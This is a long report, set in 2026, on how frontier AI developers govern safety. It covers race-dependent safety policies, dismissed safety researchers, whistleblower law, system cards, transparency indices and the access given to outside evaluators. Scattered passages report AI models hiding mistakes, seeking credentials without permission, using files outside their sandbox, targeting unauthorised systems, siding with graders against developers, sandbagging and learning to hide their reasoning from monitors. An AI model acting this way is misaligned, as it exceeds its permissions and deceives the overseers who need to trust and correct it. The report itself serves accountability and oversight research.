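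| If rivals are less careful | May lower its safeguards on three conditions | Promises to delay only in two situations | May make some protections depend on what rivals adopt |

OpenAI's advisory group can't stop a release. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without them. The board can reverse those decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand information. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide on releases together, but the policy sets no procedure for when they disagree. They then report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body created to choose some of the company's directors.

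At both companies, the person responsible for growth also has a leading say on risk. The advantage is that a chief executive can order a delay that no safety team could impose. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. But a chief executive who wants to release a model has to persuade very few people.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Before February 2026, Anthropic's safety promise did not depend on what its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures couldn't keep up.

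Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. In it, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving highly capable models:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
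- Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong arguments of that kind. It will delay until it can "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors".

If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but "will not necessarily delay". None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay when it is in a close race with even one careless competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, companies give up the most safety when the race is close.

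Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, gives a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

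Anthropic (2026) reported on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an automated research threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. The timing supports the worry about incentives, but it also supports a less flattering reading, that Anthropic gave up the promise just as it was about to become hard to keep.

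In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who pushed for the change defends it by pointing out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the post accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. A critic in the post's forum discussion replies that the company could have written a conditional promise in the first place, and calls the change from an unconditional policy "massive". The critic's argument is stronger, because a right to amend a promise openly is different from a promise that lapses when a competitor behaves badly.

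As a check on using rivals as an excuse, the new policy requires both the board and the Trust to approve going ahead if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic can also still pause when the policy doesn't require it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said it had decided on November's delay to pretraining independently of any security incidents. Dropping the pledge therefore did not end Anthropic's pauses, but outsiders now have less basis for predicting them.

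OpenAI's adjustment clause has a different trigger. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in a risk area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must also meet three conditions:

- it judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it will "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment";
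- it keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to validate that claim.

OpenAI reasons that once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere, strict safeguards on its own model prevent less harm. This is sound for misuse by a novice, who can switch to the other product. It is much weaker for an accident during testing, because a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's own agents less dangerous.

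The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it partly works. If every developer had the same clause, none could use it to fall below the least careful developer, but all of them could drop to just above that level. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100 and one company released a dangerous model at 40. A rival at 90 could then drop to 41 and still satisfy this condition. The first condition might prevent that drop, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition.

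A company can also change its framework just before the relevant rules first apply. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it activated that standard for the first time, with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said the relevant biological threats were more likely to come from jailbreaks than from stolen weights. Not every revision makes a policy weaker. Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments in 2024 because the old one led to rushed testing, and in April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to demand outside reviews.

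### Competition for staff, computing power and attention

A product team can show that a new model brought in users or revenue, but a safety team that prevents an accident has nothing comparable, and its work may appear on the product team's schedule only as a delay. OpenAI faced this kind of choice with GPT-4o, when user ratings were good but testers were uneasy. Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can require sacrifices from several parts of the company and conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It publishes safety goals partly to put pressure on itself, although it doesn't treat them as hard commitments.

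Promises of resources for safety work can also fail. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team, after its two leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Because the pledge was for a fixed amount, it would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. If the total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of it.

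Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If a task that needed 100 chips now needs 120, a company with a fixed number of chips can do about 17% less of that work. That loss gives research teams a reason to ask for exemptions or for monitors that use less computing power.

The position of OpenAI's safety staff is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Moving specialists into product teams could help them influence a model earlier, but it could also leave them reporting to managers whose main goal is to release it.

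Directors are supposed to correct for these pressures, but they learn about most problems from the managers they oversee. The warnings before the Hugging Face attack didn't even reach the leaders who restarted the tests, so OpenAI's board had little chance of hearing them in time. Anthropic's board and Trust receive each risk report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it, except when the case relies heavily on rivals' risks.

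A board may also struggle to use the powers it has. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board that blocked a major release would probably face less resistance, but it would need evidence that would convince employees and investors who stood to gain from the release.

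### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Employees can give directors and outside assessors information that management hasn't passed on, so the dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang matters beyond OpenAI. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni also worked on OpenAI's own inquiry. Wang, a program manager on the safety team, had helped popularise the idea of "pacing" AI development. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

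OpenAI had begun a leak inquiry after The Information's September report on Astra's reasoning design. Hindustan Times reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, whom investigators suspected of passing on secrets. Greenblatt denies being the source. A week after the checks, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

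Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email, which she had needed for recruiting and had asked to have removed nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny leaking confidential information.

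OpenAI says an investigation found that the dismissed researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI said in an internal memo that it agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and does not "terminate employees for raising concerns". In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni says instead that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

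The public evidence can't settle this. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and disappearing messages make a leak harder to investigate even when nobody has done anything wrong. But Korbak calls using such messages ordinary good security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled.

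Among the remaining staff, that uncertainty may do as much harm as proven retaliation. They can see that people who worked closely with outsiders lost their jobs, but not which actions to avoid, so the safest response is to say less. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from one side of the dispute, though one would expect that reaction.

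OpenAI's terms for its new assessors could add to this caution. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee contacts Apollo Research without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to more people. But an employee worried about a manager's decision may need to talk to an assessor before the company knows. Korbak has asked companies to set clear rules for contact with auditors, which would also protect company secrets better than leaving employees to guess.

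### Legal protection and its gaps

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report serious risks. A frontier developer may not retaliate against these employees for reporting if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

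The law covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. A contractor, or a product engineer who happens to find a problem, may not qualify. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An OpenAI employee who saw agents leaving notes for one another in May 2026 had a good reason to speak up, but might have struggled to show that the notes were evidence of a risk on that scale.

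Reporting a breach of the act may be easier, because the act requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it. But companies may keep their legal duties and voluntary promises in separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for its duties under Californian and European rules, and it says the *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond those rules. An employee who reports a breach of one of these extra practices may therefore not be reporting a breach of the law. Vague promises also make breaches harder to report, because it is hard to prove that a company failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

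Other rules fill some of the gaps. An older, general California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or their superiors. It does not cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal. In the European Union, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had whistleblower protection since August 2026. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would protect AI workers nationwide, including contractors.

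Companies can promise more than the law requires. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports about breaches of its policy, lets staff choose who receives their reports and promises to protect staff from retaliation. It also says that no non-disparagement agreement will stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. OpenAI gave up enforcing such agreements against former staff in 2024, after a public outcry over exit papers that put their vested shares at risk.

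SB 53 does not list journalists or outside assessors among the people employees can safely report to, so Korbak's conversations with METR probably would not have been protected disclosures, even if they had concerned a catastrophic risk. Balesni's internal warnings fit the law better, but they were about designs that might make future models harder to monitor, and a court could find that danger too general to qualify. Adding accredited assessors to the list would let staff safely take technical concerns to the outsiders best able to judge them, and the assessors' duty of confidentiality would still protect the company's designs.

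## What companies publish about their models

People who can't question a developer's staff depend on what the company chooses to publish. For a new model, that is mainly the system card.

### One system card, claim by claim

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 with the model on 22 September. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released newer flagships since then, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), but the card is still a good example of what a company publishes when it discloses more than most.

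| Anthropic's claim | Support in the executive summary | What a reader can check unaided |
|---|---|---|
| The model has abilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones | Only modest differences from Claude Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses | Whether the argument fits the earlier card and Anthropic's policy |
| AI has not doubled the pace of Anthropic's development | Internal measures, and outside tests with consistent findings | Very little |
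| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | A reference to the August Risk Report | The published parts of that report |
| The cyber safeguards are about as robust as those on Claude Fable 5.1 | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | Whether known jailbreaks work on the public model |
| The model rarely refuses harmless requests | Anthropic's standard tests | How it answers the reader's own requests |

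The first three claims matter most for catastrophic risk and are the hardest for a reader to check. On biology, Anthropic argues mainly by comparing each model with the previous one, so it doesn't have to repeat the whole case each time. But a series of modest improvements can add up to a large one. When Anthropic reported another modest gain in November, thezvi doubted that the company would catch the decisive step in advance using this method.

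In May, Anthropic also changed its threshold from whether a model could "significantly help threat actors" to whether it could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", as thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* points out. Anthropic called this a revision in its policy but a clarification in the Opus 4.8 card. The new wording matters for Opus 5.5 because Anthropic argues that the model's failures limit its ability to substitute for such expertise. A reader who missed the change could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had ruled out significant help.

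The claim about AI research depends on measurements that only Anthropic can make. According to thezvi, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a different, internal model, so it doesn't contradict the September card. But 1.9 is so close to the threshold of 2 that the choice of method can determine whether an estimate falls above or below it.

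For misalignment, Anthropic refers readers to a separate Risk Report, which it published in redacted form. Anthropic also writes that Opus 5.5 matches or beats two earlier models "on all cyber evaluations we report in this system card", but readers can't tell from this wording how many other cyber evaluations it ran.

Anthropic does include results that reflect badly on Opus 5.5. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. In long conversations, it did worse than Opus 5 on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic was similarly open in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). It reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside its sandbox in 3.1% of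 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. It also disclosed that the new model suspected more often than other recent Claude models did that it was being tested, which gives readers a reason to discount the improvement.

Anyone can compare a company's documents with one another. On 1 September, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had targeted unauthorised systems in 56% of runs on its test based on the Hugging Face attack. Its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, published two days later, gave 48% for what appears to be the same test. The difference may have a simple explanation, such as different tasks or a different definition of failure. But OpenAI wrote the test, and readers can't rerun it to find out.

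Change logs help too. In February, Anthropic corrected a commitment in the Opus 4.6 card so that it covered "all future frontier models" above a certain capability instead of "all future models". Anthropic said the correction restored the original wording from the Opus 4.5 card, which readers can confirm in that card. OpenAI (2026) revised Astra's card on 22 September and again a week later, so citations of a card should include the version's date.

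### How researchers score disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses what it pays the people who label its data. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. Seven of them, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

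Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that AI companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies had become less open about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release. Publishing a model's weights didn't guarantee a good score, since DeepSeek and Meta both did badly.

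The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but both changes partly reflect how the index was compiled. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, while for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* they asked companies to submit it, and the companies disclosed facts that had not been public. In 2025 the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Without xAI and Midjourney, two of the added companies, the 2025 average would be about 45, so those two account for roughly 5 of the 18 points lost.

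The index measures how much a company discloses, so it can't show whether the disclosures are true or the models safe. IBM's score of 95 means only that IBM is open about its models. The index also goes out of date quickly. The 2025 edition covers Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, all of which now have successors.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, tries to grade companies on what they do as well as what they disclose. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, using public material and a company survey. Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports which companies answered the survey.

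| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | D- | No |

Every company's grade for information sharing was at least as high as its overall grade, so the reviewers evidently think better of what companies disclose than of what they do. The four companies that ignored the survey came last. They may have lost marks because the reviewers had less evidence, or careless companies may be less willing to answer. The grades don't show which explanation is right. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies had also answered the previous survey. Since that edition,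 OpenAI's grade has fallen from C+ to C and Meta's has risen from D to D+.

The grades also depend on the reviewers' judgement of how large the dangers are. They gave their lowest grades for existential safety, where the best was a D+, and experts disagree more about that risk than about most others. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades don't certify how models perform in use. The startup Gray Swan tests that directly, and its results for two Google models differ in ways a single company grade can't express. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a cheating rate of 62.8%, while Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to hijack with hidden instructions, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

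In 2023, 15 companies made eight promises to the US government, including to test their models, protect the models' weights and report the models' limitations. Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues turned each promise into a scoring scheme and looked for public evidence that the companies had kept it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

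A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security might score zero if it disclosed nothing about it. The first seven companies' promises also covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, so on a literal reading a company could release a weaker model without having to report on it.

### Which secrets are justified

Companies have good reason to hide working jailbreaks and the exact rules of their filters from attackers. They also need to keep some test questions private, because a model trained on them will score too well. But an attacker learns very little from the number of attacks a company tried, the share that succeeded, or the score that would have crossed a threshold. A company could also keep the details of its model-weight security secret and still name the standard it meets and the outsider who checked.

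Companies also withhold information about their models as trade secrets. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists their size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. This secrecy is understandable, since the information could save a rival months of work. That reason doesn't apply to how long evaluators had with a model or how often it misbehaved, because neither would help a rival build anything. Design choices that affect safety are harder cases. For example, outsiders asked how much of its reasoning GPT-6 Astra does without writing it down, which is both a trade secret and a safety property. A company can resolve some of these cases by showing the design in confidence to someone who doesn't compete with it.

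Legal risk probably explains much of the silence about training data. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* says that GPT-5.2 was trained on public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers, a description that would fit almost any developer's model. A more precise list could help copyright owners sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. Companies have an obvious interest in staying silent, but the public has much less reason to accept it, because the missing facts may show whether a company broke the law.

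Companies also hold back results because the science is unfinished, and a weakly supported number can mislead people when it's repeated without its caveats. Usually that is a reason to publish the uncertainty too, as METR did with its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's correction of Astra's health scores shows that developers can also fix mistakes openly after publishing.

### How openness can cost a company

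In September OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that these included hiding mistakes, seeking credentials without permission and uploading files to the public internet. OpenAI said it was reporting the incidents voluntarily because the industry had no common standard for disclosure. In the same week Anthropic said about 30,000 AI agents were working inside the company at any time, and it used 6% to 12% of its computing resources for safety monitoring. Companies had previously published little information of this kind about internal deployment.

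A company can avoid bad press by publishing nothing about its models' problems. Much of the criticism in eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* comes from OpenAI's own admissions that the model is harder to monitor and has reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Florida's lawsuit also uses OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update against the company. Critics and courts are entitled to use such statements, and OpenAI deserves some blame for the failures. But publishing a detailed report becomes legally riskier once a company has shareholders who can sue over a misleading sentence.

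In theory, silence should hurt a company too. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that buyers will assume the worst of a silent seller if they know it has information it could prove. Suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers would expect a silent company to score 50, the average, so every company above 50 would publish its score. Buyers would then expect 25 from those still silent, companies above 25 would publish theirs, and so on until only the worst stayed silent.

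This fails when buyers can't tell whether a silent company has any information. Anthropic knew of its three break-ins only because it had searched its records, and a company that never searches has nothing to disclose. So if disclosure is voluntary, a company can protect its reputation by not looking. A duty to search and report would remove that advantage, but only if someone checked that the company had searched.

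### Late and missing reports

In 2025 some developers released major models without first publishing a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March and published a model card, a shorter kind of system card, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a card after six weeks. OpenAI never published one for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. A developer that promises reports only for frontier models can therefore release a model without a report if it doesn't class that model as frontier.

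Google and xAI now publish cards for at least some of their models. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a collection of 28 cards, includes Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash from September 2026 and xAI's Grok 4.6 from August. The collection doesn't show whether the cards came out on time. The gap between the two companies' grades for information sharing suggests that the quality of the cards also varies.

### What users see

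Few users will read a system card. Free Systems puts Astra's at about 28,000 words, which would take nearly two hours to read at 250 words a minute. Most people see only a line under the chat box warning that the model can make mistakes, and the warning is the same whether they ask for a film recommendation or a drug dose.

A warning is more useful when it appears as the limit takes effect. If Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity or biology request, an older Claude model answers instead. In June, Anthropic had planned less open safeguards for Fable 5. A commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* thread pointed to a passage about making the model less effective at helping people build rival AI systems, with safeguards that would "not be visible to the user". A user could have spent days on poor code without knowing that the model's help had been deliberately limited. Two days after release,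 Anthropic changed the card to describe a safeguard that sends the request to an Opus model.

The White House promises on AI-made content covered audio and images but not text. Companies mainly label such content by attaching a record of the file's origin, which a screenshot removes, or by hiding a watermark in the content itself. A watermark survives some editing, but people usually need the developer's own detector to find it, and users of downloadable models can often turn watermarking off. A missing label therefore doesn't show that a person made the content.

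## Outside evaluators and their access, funding and right to publish

An outside evaluator can examine evidence that a developer has to keep secret and tell the public what conclusions the evidence supports. How far to trust the evaluator's report depends on what the developer let the evaluator see and how much influence the developer had over the result.

### What each level of access can support

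Anyone with an account can test a model through its public interface. That is enough to show that a safeguard fails, but testing for dangerous abilities requires a version with fewer safeguards, preferably before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some outside groups such versions and letting others read the raw chain of thought, where they could look for sandbagging. Evaluators need deeper access to check claims about how a model came to behave as it does, or about how the company behaves.

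| Access | Claims it can support | What evaluators still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product has an ability, or a safeguard fails | What the model can do behind its filters |
| Pre-release model with fewer safeguards, and its raw chain of thought | Estimates of the model's own abilities | Whether the model would do better after further training |
| Weights and activations | How much further training adds, and whether a probe finds a suspected property | Where a behaviour came from |
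| Checkpoints, training data and records of training runs | Whether training rewarded or concealed misbehaviour | What the company did about it |
| Monitoring records, internal messages and staff | Whether models misbehaved in internal use, and whether the company follows its own rules | Anything the company didn't record or won't hand over |

Apollo Research argues that outsiders need to see the training run because a model's tendency to scheme may peak partway through and no longer be visible by the final checkpoint, which is the one everybody tests. In July 2026, Apollo published tests on checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, in one promise-breaking scenario an earlier checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a late checkpoint did so 87% of the time. An evaluator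 with access to only the final model could not have seen that increase.

Apollo also wants records of how staff responded to warning signs. A developer might see alarming reasoning, train the model on nicer-looking examples, and do the same each time the problem returns. Each correction may be reasonable, but together they can have much the same effect as penalising the reasoning directly, which can teach a model to hide it. Nobody could detect this repeated training from one checkpoint.

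Reviewing documents takes less access. In 2025 METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and asked for more evidence in writing and in conversation. METR and Anthropic both revised their texts. A review like this can show that a conclusion follows from the evidence, but the company still chooses most of what the reviewers read.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels for grading an audit as a whole. It is the founding paper of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. Level 2 adds deeper access to private information and covers the organisation as well as its models. Levels 3 and 4 move towards continuous verification, and at level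 4 the conclusions should hold even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

A level 1 audit can support a claim about one model at one time, provided the company was honest. Supporting a claim that no model tried to evade monitoring at any point in a year requires auditors who stay for the whole year and can search the company's records themselves.

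### The programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". A month later OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, an interpretability company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out most of Anthropic's terms, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's posts at length.

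| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Apollo: covert misbehaviour and its detection. METR: misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce: alignment tests. Goodfire: model internals during training |
| Staff and duration | Six METR staff, from October 2026 | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
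| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | Apollo and Transluce: people OpenAI has approved, though assessors can ask for others |
| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Internal Slack messages. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is infeasible, insecure or a risk to intellectual property |
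| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute a redaction in public | Confidential information. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo: two reports. Transluce: nothing on models used only internally. Goodfire: mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Anthropic gives METR broader access but withholds its models' architecture, which leaves a significant gap. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra was about how much of its reasoning happens without text. If a similar dispute arose over an Anthropic model, METR could not check the design and would have to infer the answer from the model's behaviour.

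Anthropic is much stricter with other evaluators than with METR. It is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and needs permission to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

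At OpenAI, Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if it has its own evidence or OpenAI formally attests that the statement is true. This rule guards against publishing one person's mistake, but it also lets OpenAI withhold information that employees are best placed to provide. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI has also agreed not to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

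METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. It covers one training run, within which METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, still depended on an agreement about its scope.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack. An evaluator with Slack access might have found the messages about agents misusing OpenAI's package server in May. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in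 many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams.

Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw auditors still negotiating for small improvements in access.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promises "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and monitoring systems.

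The critics are right about the promise, because an employee would not normally need the company's approval to discuss work with a colleague. Apollo Research had itself set a similar standard in September, when it argued on *Our blog* that meaningful external testing requires embedded evaluators with "employee-equivalent access".

But OpenAI's terms have improved in some ways. In an earlier pilot, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, whom OpenAI's staff accompanied on site. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo can now at least explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a further eight weeks in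 early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions and so come closer to the company conduct that critics want checked.

### Testing a model without revealing the questions

When evaluators send test questions through a developer's interface, the developer can read them and could train its next model on them. In August 2026, AVERI and Google DeepMind published a pilot designed to hide the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluator. MINT Research describes how the pilot worked.

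They used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Both sides first had to approve the code. Either side could hide parts containing trade secrets, but the hidden parts could use only operations from an approved list, none of which could send data over the network. The hardware then attested to which code it had loaded, and the encrypted questions and the weights went into the enclave. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers from its test.

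AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, on unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with questions about harmful content in Singapore. The pilot was an advance on a 2024 demonstration that used GPT-2, a model too old to raise the same concerns about secrecy.

AVERI still had to place some trust in Google. Rewriting the whole model with publicly available components would have taken too much work, so some proprietary code remained that AVERI could not inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. A company determined to cheat might exploit either weakness, although nobody has suggested that Google did.

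The encryption added less than 5% to the computing needed, and most of the cost came from legal agreements and code review. This model fitted on a single chip, so the next step is to run the method on clusters of machines. Long agent tests would be harder still, since an agent may need network access that the enclave blocks.

Google received a confidential report, and the partners published no safety score. Blind testing can stop a company from studying the questions in advance, but it doesn't give the evaluator a right to publish the results.

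### Who selects, pays and edits

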